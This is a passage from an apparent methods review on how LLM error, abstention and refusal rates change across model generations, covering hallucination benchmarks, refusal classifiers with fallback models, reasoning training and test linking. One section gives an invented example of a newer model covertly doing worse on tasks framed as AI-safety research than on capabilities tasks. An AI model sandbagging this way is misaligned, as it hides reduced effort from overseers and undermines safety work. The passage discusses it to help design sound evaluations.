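*PhantomBench*, the set of questions about invented concepts, provides a different check because its hallucination rate has the same denominator for every model. In both the Gemma and Qwen families, the newer model made up more answers. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 had a rate of 73.3%, the highest of the six main models. A Mistral model was second at 33.9%, so the older Gemma 2 cannot have exceeded that. Qwen 2.5 had a rate of 9.1%, and Qwen 3 had a higher one. Models that often abstained on invented concepts also tended to abstain more on real ones, so some of the low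 rates may reflect a general reluctance to answer.

### OpenAI's SimpleQA comparison

In OpenAI's September 2025 comparison of two models on SimpleQA, the older o4-mini answered nearly every question, while the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on about half and had almost the same accuracy.

The newer model's error rate and hallucination rate are both about a third of the older model's. The two measures show a similar drop because the models failed on nearly the same number of questions, 76 and 78 per hundred. The measures give different results for Claude 4.1 Opus and Fable 5.2 because the number of failures fell by two-thirds.

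OpenAI's gpt-5-thinking-mini also did better than o4-mini would have done by abstaining at random. If o4-mini had randomly withheld answers until it answered only 48% of the questions, it would have got about 12% of all questions right and 36% wrong. At the same coverage, gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong. Either it could answer more of the questions correctly, or it was more likely to withhold wrong answers than right ones, or both. OpenAI would need to publish o4-mini's confidence in each answer to show how much of the improvement came from better selection of which answers to withhold.

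### Refusals and fallback models

Some abstentions don't reflect what a model knows. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, describes how Anthropic's classifiers screened every prompt sent to Claude Fable 5 and kept those that appeared to concern cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or AI model engineering from reaching the model. Evaluators who sent such prompts through Anthropic's API got a refusal, and could either send the prompt to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 or count the refusal as a failure.

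The testing company Vals AI published scores for both ways of handling refusals. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% (2nd place) when Opus 4.8 answered the questions it refused, and 55.56% (94th place) when refusals counted as failures. On Vals AI's overall index, which covers many subjects, the two scores were 75.14% and 74.92%, so the gap was concentrated in the subjects that the classifiers flagged.

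The error rate hardly depends on whether the fallback model is used. With it, at most 6.8% of the GPQA answers were wrong. Without it, the error rate can't be higher, because the questions it would have answered become refusals, which are not wrong answers. An evaluator who counted correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately would have reported a low error rate and a very high abstention rate, rather than a collapse in scientific ability.

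Neither score is suitable for testing measurement invariance. If refusals count as failures, a biology question measures whether a classifier flags its topic, not what Fable 5 knows about biology. If Opus 4.8 answers in Fable 5's place, comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 on that question compares Opus 4.8 with itself. The question would then show no differential item functioning (DIF) and no progress, whatever Fable 5 knows.

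The use of fallback models also affects the AA-Omniscience figures. Artificial Analysis recorded that Opus 4.8 answered 9% of the questions put to Fable 5. For Fable 5.1, flagged prompts went to either Opus 4.8 or Opus 5. Opus 5 declines to answer less often than Opus 4.8, so the change of fallback may explain a little of Fable 5.1's higher error rate.

Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long tasks, handled this better by reporting separate results for the tasks that Fable 5 completed alone. The pass rate was 22.8% on those tasks and 17.6% on the tasks where Opus 4.8 took over. Researchers comparing generations could likewise test both models only on questions that the newer one answered itself, although their conclusions would not extend to biology or cybersecurity. They would also have to record the test date, because Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time.

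### Score changes in four open model lines

In Fan and colleagues' study of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma models, scores on a benchmark changed by an average of 8.0 percentage points, up or down, from one generation to the next. If the models' underlying performance had not changed, sampling error alone would have produced an average change of about 2.2 points. The newer generation scored lower in 47.5% of comparisons.

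The direction of change also varied between families. On a version of XSTest, which tests judgments about whether a model should refuse a request, Gemma's score rose from 64% to 77% over the three generations, while Qwen's fell from 74% to 64%. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, Mistral stayed within about a point of 51%, Gemma fell from 45% to 30%, and Qwen rose from 43% to 51% before dropping to 25%.

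Qwen's drop is suspicious because 25% is about what a model would score by guessing on four-option questions. One possible cause is the 64-token reply limit. In one of the three prompt formats, the model explains its reasoning first, and the scoring program takes the last option letter in the reply. If a newer model gives longer explanations, the limit may cut it off before it answers, and the program may pick up a letter the model was only discussing. But that format makes up only a third of each score, so it could hardly explain a 26-point fall on its own.

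Fan and colleagues kept the totals but not the answers to individual questions, so nobody can check this explanation or test the questions for DIF without running the models again. Their results are also weaker because they simplified most of the five benchmarks and two use labels assigned by a rule.

### Questions that improve and questions that get worse

A small change in a total score can conceal large changes in both directions. Cacioli (2026), in *Beyond the Mean*, measured this with the reliable change index, which clinical psychologists use to judge whether a patient's score has changed by more than measurement error. Cacioli treated each question as a patient and asked two pairs of small open models 2,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, ten times each. The index for a question is

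RCI = (p_2 − p_1)/S

where p_1 and p_2 are the shares of correct answers from the older and newer model, and S is the standard error of the difference. A value above 1.96 counts as a reliable improvement and one below −1.96 as a reliable decline.

Between Qwen 2.5 and Qwen 3, accuracy rose from 44.9% to 47.7%. Cacioli classed 306 questions as improved and 254 as worse, so the published gain was the small difference between two much larger changes. Qwen 3 did better than Qwen 2.5 at physics, economics and psychology but worse at law. For the other pair, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, Cacioli gives two conflicting totals of changed questions, 426 and 591, so the Qwen results are safer to use.

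The cut-off is too lenient for questions of middling difficulty. Cacioli uses one value of S for all questions, and for the Qwen pair a difference of two correct answers out of ten counts as reliable. Two models that each had a 50% chance of answering a question correctly would differ by at least that much about half the time. Cacioli's check against chance does not solve this, because it appears to swap the two models' results question by question, which makes the direction of each change random but leaves its size the same. With 560 changes, about 280 would then be improvements, and the number would seldom exceed 299, the limit Cacioli reports. The check therefore tests whether improvements outnumber declines, and they do so only slightly more than chance would produce.

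Most of the Qwen changes are nevertheless too large to be noise. In 84% of the changed questions, the difference was at least four answers out of ten, and the median difference was nine.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, used a stricter method on larger models. They put 900 questions to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, asking each model every question 50 times with the same settings. The questions came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following precise instructions). A question counted as changed only if the difference between models was at least 20 percentage points and statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

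| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in score (points) | Questions improved | Questions worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | Omni-MATH | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| GPT-5.4 to 5.5 | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | Omni-MATH | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| GPT-5.5 to 5.6 Sol | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |

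On every benchmark, each upgrade made some questions easier and others harder, as did the direct move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol. To test for noise, which Cacioli's check did not do, Xu and Wu shuffled each question's 100 answers between the two models and repeated the analysis 1,000 times. This produced no false changes. Running each model only once would have missed much of the pattern. In a random draw of one answer per model, only 87 of the 202 declines showed up as a change from right to wrong.

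A change in a single ability can't explain these results, or GPT-4's uneven gains on easy and hard questions, unless the questions' parameters also changed. Xu and Wu describe another study that fitted a single-ability IRT model to 18 GPT models. In that model, all the estimated changes between two releases must go in the same direction, so it would not show the mixture Xu and Wu found.

However, mixed changes may reflect ordinary variation between training runs rather than a difference between generations. Each release is a single model, and two models that OpenAI trained in the same way from different random starting points might also differ on a tenth of the questions. Neither study includes such a pair. Adding one would be the most useful extension of this work, because it would show how much of the change between releases exceeds that variation.

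Xu and Wu also chose benchmarks on which the models' answers varied. In their initial screening, answers varied on only 2 of 30 MMLU-Pro questions, so the share of changed questions would probably be much lower on a benchmark like MMLU-Pro.

On IFBench, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points lower than GPT-5.5 under the strict scoring rule, which requires the exact format, but only 0.04 points lower under the loose rule, which ignores certain surface differences. Out of 15,000 replies, format failures rose from 771 to 1,352, while other wrong answers rose from 4,528 to 4,534. The newer model was about as good at the underlying tasks, but its format failures would be a real problem for a company whose software reads the replies automatically.

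Xu and Wu found almost no abstention, counting ten refusals in 135,000 replies, all on IFBench. By contrast, gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained on half of SimpleQA, which suggests that abstention depends heavily on the type of question and prompt. A developer's abstention rate on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another.

### Agent reliability over 24 months

Agents are language models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser or a database. The Princeton study *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released from early 2024 to mid-2026, on 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 customer service tasks from τ-bench. It ran each task five times, and also varied the wording and introduced faults.

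Overall reliability improved only slightly over the 24 months, although accuracy rose considerably. The reliability gains were moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. The models' stated confidence became noticeably better calibrated, but the models did not become consistently better at distinguishing their successes from their failures, and some of the newest were worse at it on GAIA. The models' results still varied from run to run.

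The measure of run-to-run consistency is hard to interpret because it can fall as a model improves. For each task, it is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. A model that always fails gets the same perfect score as one that always succeeds, and a model that succeeds half the time gets zero. Suppose a task has discrimination 1 and a model's ability rises from two units below the task's difficulty to exactly that difficulty. The model's success rate rises from 12% to 50%, but its consistency falls from 0.58 to 0.

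This could help explain why smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The Princeton researchers suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a task, but small models may also be consistent because they fail the same tasks every time.

The settings also differed between generations. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, to zero where they could. Reasoning models don't offer that setting, so the researchers ran them with their defaults. Most of the newer models are reasoning models, so their runs probably contained randomness that the older models' runs did not, and the study may understate the improvement in consistency.

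Faulty tasks also distorted the results. Earlier research had found errors in 24 of τ-bench's original 50 airline tasks. Removing those tasks raised every agent's accuracy and improved calibration, because an agent that is confident and right looks overconfident when the answer key is wrong.

### What the records support without an invariance test

None of these records includes a test of whether the questions work the same way for each generation, but they are still useful for practical comparisons. A company that wants to know which model makes fewer mistakes on questions like those in AA-Omniscience can compare error rates directly, as long as the questions, prompt and grader are the same. It doesn't need to know whether the newer model has more knowledge, more caution or a better memory of its training data.

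Determining which of these changed would require the missing test, which Artificial Analysis is probably best placed to run. Its AA-Omniscience benchmark records abstentions separately, gives every model the same permission to decline, and covers dozens of models. Its researchers could match older and newer models on overall results, then check which questions the newer ones answer, decline or get wrong unusually often. They would have to count different effort settings of one model as a single model and exclude answers from a fallback.

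## Experiments that keep the items and change the training or instructions

Each release changes several parts of training at once, so a record of releases rarely shows which part changed the error or abstention rate. Researchers can separate these effects in experiments by keeping the questions fixed, changing one thing about the model or its instructions, and seeing how the answers change. Most of these experiments use open-weight models because they need access to a model's earlier training stages, weights or internal activity.

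### Reasoning training and unanswerable questions

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after training in step-by-step reasoning. Its 20 datasets contain over 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise or ask for an opinion, and others leave out necessary information, such as a dog's weight in a question about its dose of medicine. The researchers made some of the questions by deleting the context from mathematics and science problems.

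The main measure is abstention recall, the share of these questions on which a model abstains. Unlike the hallucination rate, it has the same denominator for every model. Caveats, requests for clarification and corrections of a false premise count as abstentions, so the category is much broader than SimpleQA's "not attempted".

The researchers used two pairs of models to isolate the effect of reasoning training. The first pair is Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and DeepSeek R1 Distill, which is the same model fine-tuned on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1. The second is Qwen 2.5 32B and s1.1, which is the same model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of reasoning. The researchers also tested the Tülu 3 series, for which Ai2 released a version after each stage of post-training.

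| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 78% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill (same model after reasoning training) | 81% | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 (same model after reasoning training) | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.1 70B base | 50% | 49% |
| Tülu 3 70B after supervised fine-tuning | 70% | 57% |
| Tülu 3 70B after training on preferences | 79% | 67% |
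| Tülu 3 70B after reinforcement learning | 79% | 66% |

Reasoning training lowered recall by 20 points in one pair and 28 in the other, while accuracy rose slightly. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding correct answers makes models more likely to give definite ones. The Tülu results support this only weakly, because the reinforcement learning stage, which used such rewards, lowered recall by one point in the 70-billion-parameter model and two in the 8-billion one. The large drops occurred in models that learned to reason by imitating examples, and probably nearly all of those examples end in a definite answer.

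The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer. This suggests that the training changed their decision to answer more than their ability to notice a problem. But when the grader also read the reasoning, it counted more replies to answerable questions as abstentions, so the models also expressed doubt about some questions that had answers.

The test conditions differed slightly within each pair. The researchers stopped the reasoning models' reasoning after about 4,000 tokens and added "Final Answer" before the reply. This cue, which the original models did not get, may have discouraged abstention. The automatic grader agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it made the same mistakes with both models in a pair, those mistakes would shrink the gap between them, not create it. But the researchers checked the grader only on answers from GPT-4o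 and Llama 3.1 70B, neither of which is a reasoning model.

In the Tülu models, supervised fine-tuning and preference training raised abstention recall on most kinds of question, but post-training lowered it on questions with missing context, most sharply during supervised fine-tuning. A DIF test on the abstention part of those missing-context items would probably flag them, even though average recall rose. Part of that rise may come from practice, because the Tülu training data included examples from one of the 20 datasets.

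These results may not carry over to closed frontier models. Companies do not release the version of a model from just before its reasoning training, so outsiders cannot make the same before-and-after comparison. The one closed reasoning model in the study, OpenAI's o1, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%, and raising its reasoning effort had no consistent effect. A developer can also teach a model to abstain during reasoning training, which may be why gpt-5-thinking-mini declined so many SimpleQA questions.

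### Giving every model the same practice

Developers can prepare a model for a type of question without showing it the test. *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt, 2024) treats this as legitimate, or at least unavoidable, but shows that it distorts comparisons between generations.

They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They divided the models at November 2023, because developers' reports began to mention such preparation around then. To compare the two groups at equal computing power, they fitted

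A = α max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

where A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in pre-training, c is the point at which scores start to rise above the chance level r, and N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones. The coefficient θ is therefore the newer models' average lead. It was 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

The researchers then fine-tuned all 56 models on the same practice material. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly and the newer ones only a little. Afterwards, θ was close to zero and not statistically significant on either benchmark.

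Two further experiments support the explanation. In the first, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave the practice only to copies of older models. The copies then outperformed the originals by about as much as the newer models had, and this lead disappeared when both groups were given the practice.

The second experiment changed the format of the questions. On two other benchmarks, newer models had no lead when the researchers took as the answer the text to which a model assigned the highest probability. Newer models had a large lead when the researchers listed the options and asked for a choice, as MMLU does. On MMLU, the lead vanished when the researchers used the format without listed options. The newer models were therefore mainly better at multiple choice and did not necessarily know more. Leaked questions are unlikely to explain the lead, since it depended on the format.

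Experiments that keep the items and change the training or instructions can detect a shift that affects every question equally, but tests for differential item functioning (DIF) miss it. Giving older models the same training as newer ones can show how much of the gain between generations that training explains.

The result concerns models with equal computing power. Newer models often had more, so they could still be better overall. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that, among the best models, the improvement since November 2023 in accuracy for a given amount of computing power was about a sixth as large after the adjustment.

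In a follow-up, *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) applied the method more widely, fine-tuning 61 models on the training set of each of 24 benchmarks to produce 1,464 fine-tuned models. Before fine-tuning, the model rankings often differed between benchmarks, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.52 between pairs of benchmarks. After fine-tuning, the average was 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs.

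The share of variation in scores explained by a single underlying factor also rose, from 70% before practice to 86% after it. Matching models on one ability score is safer when one factor dominates, because a mixture of abilities can produce false DIF. However, the researchers excluded six benchmarks with anomalies, such as fine-tuning that failed to improve more than a fifth of the models. The improvement in agreement therefore applies to benchmarks on which practice works.

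### Skills that equal practice may wrongly remove

Giving models equal practice removes differences in their familiarity with a benchmark's format and style. It may also remove differences in real skill, because models that practice on 600,000 mathematics problems learn mathematics as well as the format.

A developer might teach a newer model to solve word problems during pre-training when the older model never learned how. Anyone who uses the two released models will notice the difference. If an evaluator then teaches the older model the same skill, the gap will close, and the newer model's lead will look like an artefact of the test. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method compares what models could achieve after adaptation, and that direct testing is still the way to judge a model as released. Direct testing matters more for tracking the reliability of products over time.

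The adjustment also assumes that extra practice stops helping once a model has had enough. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues take the fact that older models caught up as some evidence for this. But the older models may have caught up because fine-tuning harmed the newer ones. The standard settings did lower accuracy for several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, so the researchers trained those more gently. Choosing the best of five learning rates for each newer model moved the estimated lead on MMLU only from −0.5 to +0.5 points, so harm from fine-tuning is unlikely to explain the result on that benchmark.

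Zhang and colleagues provide further evidence that the fine-tuned rankings reflect something already in the models. Before any fine-tuning, they ranked base models by how well the models predicted text written in 2025. These rankings agreed well with the benchmark rankings after fine-tuning (average τ of 0.78). For instruction-tuned models, the average was only 0.51, so this evidence is weaker for the kind of model that people use.

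Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model separately on 1,000 practice examples from each of four datasets. Its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, differed by more than 16 percentage points depending on the dataset. A trend adjusted by fine-tuning models on one dataset could therefore look quite different if another were used.

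One proposed method needs almost no practice material. The model first trains on a single question with a known answer. It then trains on the benchmark's questions without their answers, earning a reward whenever its reply matches the one it gives most often. In published results, versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning led the base model by an average of 27 points. After this training, the average lead nearly vanished, although a version that had learned from DeepSeek R1 kept an advantage.

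Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning reflect familiarity with the task, but two problems weaken their evidence. The published scores came from different papers, so differences in testing may account for some of the 27 points. The experiment also trained the base model with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, which is how developers had trained several of the fine-tuned versions. The base model should therefore catch up whether that training teaches format or reasoning.

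Equal practice in its present form is unsuitable for studying abstention. The practice sets give an answer to every question, and the reward for matching the most common reply does not favour abstaining when unsure. Either method could remove the differences in willingness to answer that an analyst wants to measure. A better practice set would include some "I don't know" replies, but which questions should have them depends on what each model knows.

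Some companies do not easily let customers fine-tune their closed models. Even when a company does, outsiders cannot be sure that its fine-tuning service trains two generations in the same way. Changing the question format is more practical, since evaluators can at least compare results on multiple-choice and open-ended questions.

### Penalties in the prompt and penalties in training

An experiment can also keep the model fixed and change what the prompt says about errors, which takes less compute than retraining it. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 frontier models that they would lose 1, 5, 25 or 100 points for a wrong answer, allowed them to abstain and asked them to maximise their score. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA and MedQA, a set of medical exam questions.

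When a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 100, a model scores best by answering only when it is at least about 99% confident. But the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong, and these rates hardly changed with the penalty. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets 90% of questions right and 10% wrong averages −9.1 points per question, while one that always abstains scores zero.

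Mohamadi and colleagues conclude that instructions cannot override training that favours any answer over none. The models may instead have been more than 99% confident in their wrong answers, which would make answering look worthwhile even at the highest penalty. The problem would then be overconfidence rather than a failure to follow instructions. Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring the models' confidence in each answer.

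The choice of questions probably matters too, because a model can try to work out the answer to a school mathematics or exam question, but it either remembers an obscure date or doesn't. The near-zero abstention rates on these three benchmarks are therefore weak evidence of how the same models would behave on AA-Omniscience.

Mohamadi and colleagues then built the penalty into training, a method they call Reinforced Hesitation. During reinforcement learning, the reward function deducts L points for an error and nothing for an abstention. They trained copies of Qwen3-1.7B on logic puzzles about who is lying, with nearly identical settings apart from L.

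With no penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never abstained. With penalties of 1 to 5, errors fell below 2%, and the models abstained on 5% to 10% of the easy puzzles and 60% to 95% of the hard ones. With a penalty of 20, the model abstained on everything.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a larger model, Qwen3.5-4B, on hard problems from the MATH benchmark.

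| Penalty in training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6% | 11.4% | about 0% | 88.6% |
| 1 | 87.6% | 6.3% | about 6% | 93% |
| 10 | 62.9% | 2.8% | 34.4% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removed nearly half of the errors and lowered accuracy by only one point. A penalty of 10 lowered accuracy far more, but the model was still better than chance at selecting which answers to withhold. If the first model had withheld the same share of its answers at random, it would have answered about 58% of the questions correctly and 7.5% incorrectly.

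If these were three successive releases, accuracy would appear to have fallen by 26 points, but much of that drop may not be a loss of ability. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 scored 77.5%. When the researchers asked again each time it abstained, its score rose to 92.5%, so it could solve many of the puzzles it had declined.

The abstention rate also depended on when training stopped. With a penalty of 10, abstention on easy puzzles jumped to 97% after about 80 training steps and fell back to 10% by step 300. Researchers who tested two versions from the same run could therefore reach opposite conclusions about how willing the model was to answer.

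This experiment isolates the effect of the reward better than any comparison of commercial releases could. But the models were small and each was trained on one kind of problem, whereas frontier developers combine many rewards and rarely disclose them. The researchers also trained a single model to adjust to whatever penalty the prompt stated. It responded in the right direction but only weakly, so even after this training, changing the stated penalty was not a dependable way to control the model.

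### Evidence for an answering threshold

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models actually abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold, or whether this is only a convenient description of their behavior. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and used them in four experiments.

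In the first experiment, models had to choose one of the four options, and the researchers recorded the probability each model gave its choice. The researchers rescaled these probabilities to match how often the models were right. GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly.

The second experiment added a fifth option, abstaining. GPT-4o then answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%. Its confidence in the first experiment predicted its abstentions far better than question difficulty did. Its threshold for answering was a confidence of about 77%, where it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The chance of abstaining changed gradually with confidence rather than abruptly at the threshold.

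Most of GPT-4o's abstentions did little to improve its accuracy on the questions it answered, which rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. The instructions probably contributed to the high abstention rate, because they falsely warned that some questions might have no correct option and told the model that it was better to be safe than sorry. The 77% threshold therefore describes GPT-4o only under that prompt.

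In the third experiment, Kumaran and colleagues changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B. They measured how its activity differed between questions where it was confident and questions where it was not, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time under the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time under the strongest push towards high confidence. In a statistical analysis, they attributed 67% of the effect to shifts in confidence and 26% to a change in how the model acted on a given level of confidence.

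This shows that the internal signal affects abstention, but the signal may include more than confidence. The researchers chose the two sets of questions by how much more probability Gemma gave to its best answer than to abstaining, so the difference between the sets already included some inclination to abstain. The percentage split between confidence and policy is therefore less certain than it appears.

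The fourth experiment told models to abstain below a stated confidence, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. GPT-4o abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but it did not follow the instruction literally. The stated threshold at which it was equally likely to answer and to abstain was roughly

T = 1.8 × confidence − 98

with both in per cent. At 80% confidence, this gives 46%, so GPT-4o abstained half the time when the instructions would have had it answer. The multiplier was 0.66 for Gemma 3 27B and close to 1 for a DeepSeek model. The same stated threshold thus produces different behaviour in different models.

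GPT-4o responded to thresholds, which seems to conflict with the finding that the 11 models did not respond to penalties. But the tasks differed. Mohamadi and colleagues left the models to work out the threshold from the penalty, whereas Kumaran and colleagues stated it outright. Kumaran and colleagues also used obscure facts and presented abstention as a numbered option. A single study that varied these features separately could show which of them matters.

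The second and fourth experiments can work on a closed model if its developer provides answer probabilities, as OpenAI did for GPT-4o. Developers do not provide them for many newer models. The third needs access to the model's internal activity, so only the developer could repeat it on a closed model. The approach would also be harder to apply to a model that reasons at length, because its confidence can change before it answers.

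### Twenty wordings of one instruction

The instruction in the fourth experiment initially failed with Gemma 3 27B. Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the stated threshold reached 80%, and on only 34.4% at higher thresholds. If the researchers had stopped there, they might have concluded that Gemma could not use its confidence to decide when to abstain.

Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 20 paraphrases of the instruction. At a stated threshold of 100%, 13 of the paraphrases led the tested model to abstain on more than 80% of questions, and one of those led it to abstain on all of them. The main experiment used that one. The model and the questions stayed the same, so the wording accounts for the differences in abstention.

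Choosing the most effective wording is a reasonable way to test whether a model can follow a threshold, but a poor way to compare models, because either each model gets a prompt selected for a high abstention rate or only one does. To measure a trend, evaluators would do better to give every generation the same set of paraphrases and report the spread of results. If the newer model abstains more under nearly all of them, the trend does not depend on a particular wording. If the models' order changes with the wording, the published difference is mostly due to the prompt.

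Kirichenko and colleagues found a related effect when they used a longer system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user's question) that described when to abstain. Both ordinary and reasoning models abstained more often, with little increase in needless abstention. The drop in abstention after reasoning training therefore depends partly on whether the instructions explain when to abstain.

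This kind of audit isolates sensitivity to wording and doesn't require access to a model's weights, so outsiders can run it on closed frontier models. But the results may not last, because a company can change its hidden instructions or safety filters without changing the model's name. The company may also have trained a new generation on prompts that resemble some of the paraphrases more than others.

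### Forced choice on a bias test

Abstention can also change what a score means on a benchmark that doesn't test knowledge. BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, tests whether models rely on stereotypes. In one item, a grandson and grandfather try to book a cab with a phone app, and the question is who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is "Can't be determined", and a model that picks the grandfather is relying on a stereotype.

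*Bias Similarity Measurement*, by Jeong, Ma and Houmansadr, compared bias across 30 models from several families. They found that tuned models looked fair on BBQ because they abstained, but made stereotyped choices when they had to pick a person. In the Gemma family, instruction tuning often replaced biased answers with abstentions. However, small models, such as the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, may become more biased after tuning.

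An invented example shows how this affects a trend. Suppose an older model answers 60 of 100 ambiguous questions, making 40 stereotyped choices and 20 that go against the stereotype. A newer model answers only 6 of the questions, making 4 stereotyped choices and 2 that go against the stereotype. Stereotyped choices fall from 40 to 4, but they still make up two-thirds of each model's answers. If both models kept that proportion when forced to answer all 100 questions, each would make about 67 stereotyped choices.

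Users of the newer model would still be better off on questions like these, where abstaining is correct. But this improvement in behaviour does not show that the newer model has weaker stereotypes, and it may disappear when the model has to choose, such as when ranking job applicants.

Jeong and colleagues also report that tuning barely changed the models' internal representations, with similarity scores of 0.94 to 0.97 on a scale where 1 means identical. This is only weak evidence that tuning mostly changed whether the models answered, because a small internal change can have a large effect on behaviour.

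Forcing a model to choose between answers helps to separate which answer it prefers from whether it is willing to answer. The choice may be partly artificial, since a model with no real preference could favour the first option or the more common word. Evaluators should therefore swap the order of the options. Closed frontier models may also refuse to choose however firmly evaluators ask, and the questions a model does answer may not be typical of the rest.

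### The same work described as safety or capabilities research

An abstention is visible in all of these experiments, but a model could also do worse work without saying so. In an invented example, an evaluator gives two generations of a model matched coding tasks, framed either as research on making AI safer or as research on making it more capable. The older model completes 15% of the tasks under both framings. The newer one completes 20% under the capabilities framing and 10% under the safety framing.

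The older model's results suggest that the two sets of tasks are about equally hard. If the safety tasks were harder, the older model should do worse on them too. The newer model's lower score on them therefore probably reflects how it responds to the framing.

This closely resembles DIF between generations. If the capabilities tasks measure coding ability, an older model with the newer model's ability should also complete about 20% of the safety tasks. The newer model completes 10%, so its odds of success are about 0.44 times as high, equivalent to the safety tasks being 0.81 logits harder for it. On the ETS delta scale, that is a difference of about 1.9, large enough for category C if it is also significantly greater than 1.

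The tasks are not technically harder, so the likely cause is a difference in willingness. A benchmark that scored only completed tasks would count this unwillingness as a lack of ability. On a test with equal numbers of safety and capabilities tasks, the newer model would score 15%, the same as the older one, so the score would not show the newer model's gain in coding ability.

Scoring abstentions separately would not solve the problem. The model underperforms covertly instead of openly refusing, so evaluators would count its wrong answers as failures.

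However, if the test is meant to measure how much safety research a model will complete, the newer model's lower score reflects a real difference between the models, which psychometricians call impact. The score is then a valid warning to anyone who plans to use the newer model for that work.

Matched framings isolate the effect of how a task is described, but they do not show which training step caused it. Outsiders could run the comparison on closed frontier models because it changes only the prompt. However, a result from one model in each generation might not hold for other developers' models or later releases. Outsiders would find it much harder to trace the cause, because they cannot test the unreleased versions that a developer saves during training.

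## Linking old and new tests on one scale

Evaluators change their tests over time, so a record that covers several years often combines scores from different versions of a benchmark. Comparing those scores requires a link, which is a rule for converting scores on one version into scores on the other. The link must be based on something the versions share. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) gives the two usual choices: items that appear in both versions, or test-takers who take both.

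Suppose older models average 70% on an old test and newer models average 60% on its replacement. If ten models take both tests and average 70% on the old one and 45% on the new one, the new test is much harder, and the newer models are probably better despite their lower average.

Language models are convenient as common test-takers because they don't get tired or improve with practice. Evaluators can also run a 2023 model again in 2026 if it is still available, whereas a pupil's ability will have changed over those three years.

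### The 1986 reading anomaly

The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) tests samples of American pupils. *The NAEP 1985-86 Reading Anomaly* (Beaton, Ferris and colleagues, 1988) describes how reading scores in 1986 appeared to have fallen substantially since the previous assessment among 9- and 17-year-olds, but to have risen slightly among 13-year-olds. A real drop of that size in two years, at ages 9 and 17 but not at 13, would be hard to explain. Officials suspected an error and delayed the results. According to Education Week (1990), the report they released in 1988 did not compare the scores with earlier years.

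NAEP had changed several things at once. *The 1986 NAEP Design* (1985) lists a new definition of which pupils counted as a given age, a single testing period in spring instead of three during the school year, and a set of four subjects that included computer competency. Any of these changes could alter scores even if pupils read no better or worse than before.

NAEP used what statisticians call a bridge to separate the effect of changing the test from the effect of testing different pupils. Education Week (1988) reported that NAEP was giving both the 1984 and the 1986 tests to a sample of pupils in 1988. If comparable groups take the two versions in the same year, a difference between their average scores must come from the versions. For example, suppose scores fell by 6 points between 1984 and 1986, and pupils tested in 1988 average 5 points lower on the 1986 version than on the 1984 version.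 The change of test then accounts for 5 of the 6 points.

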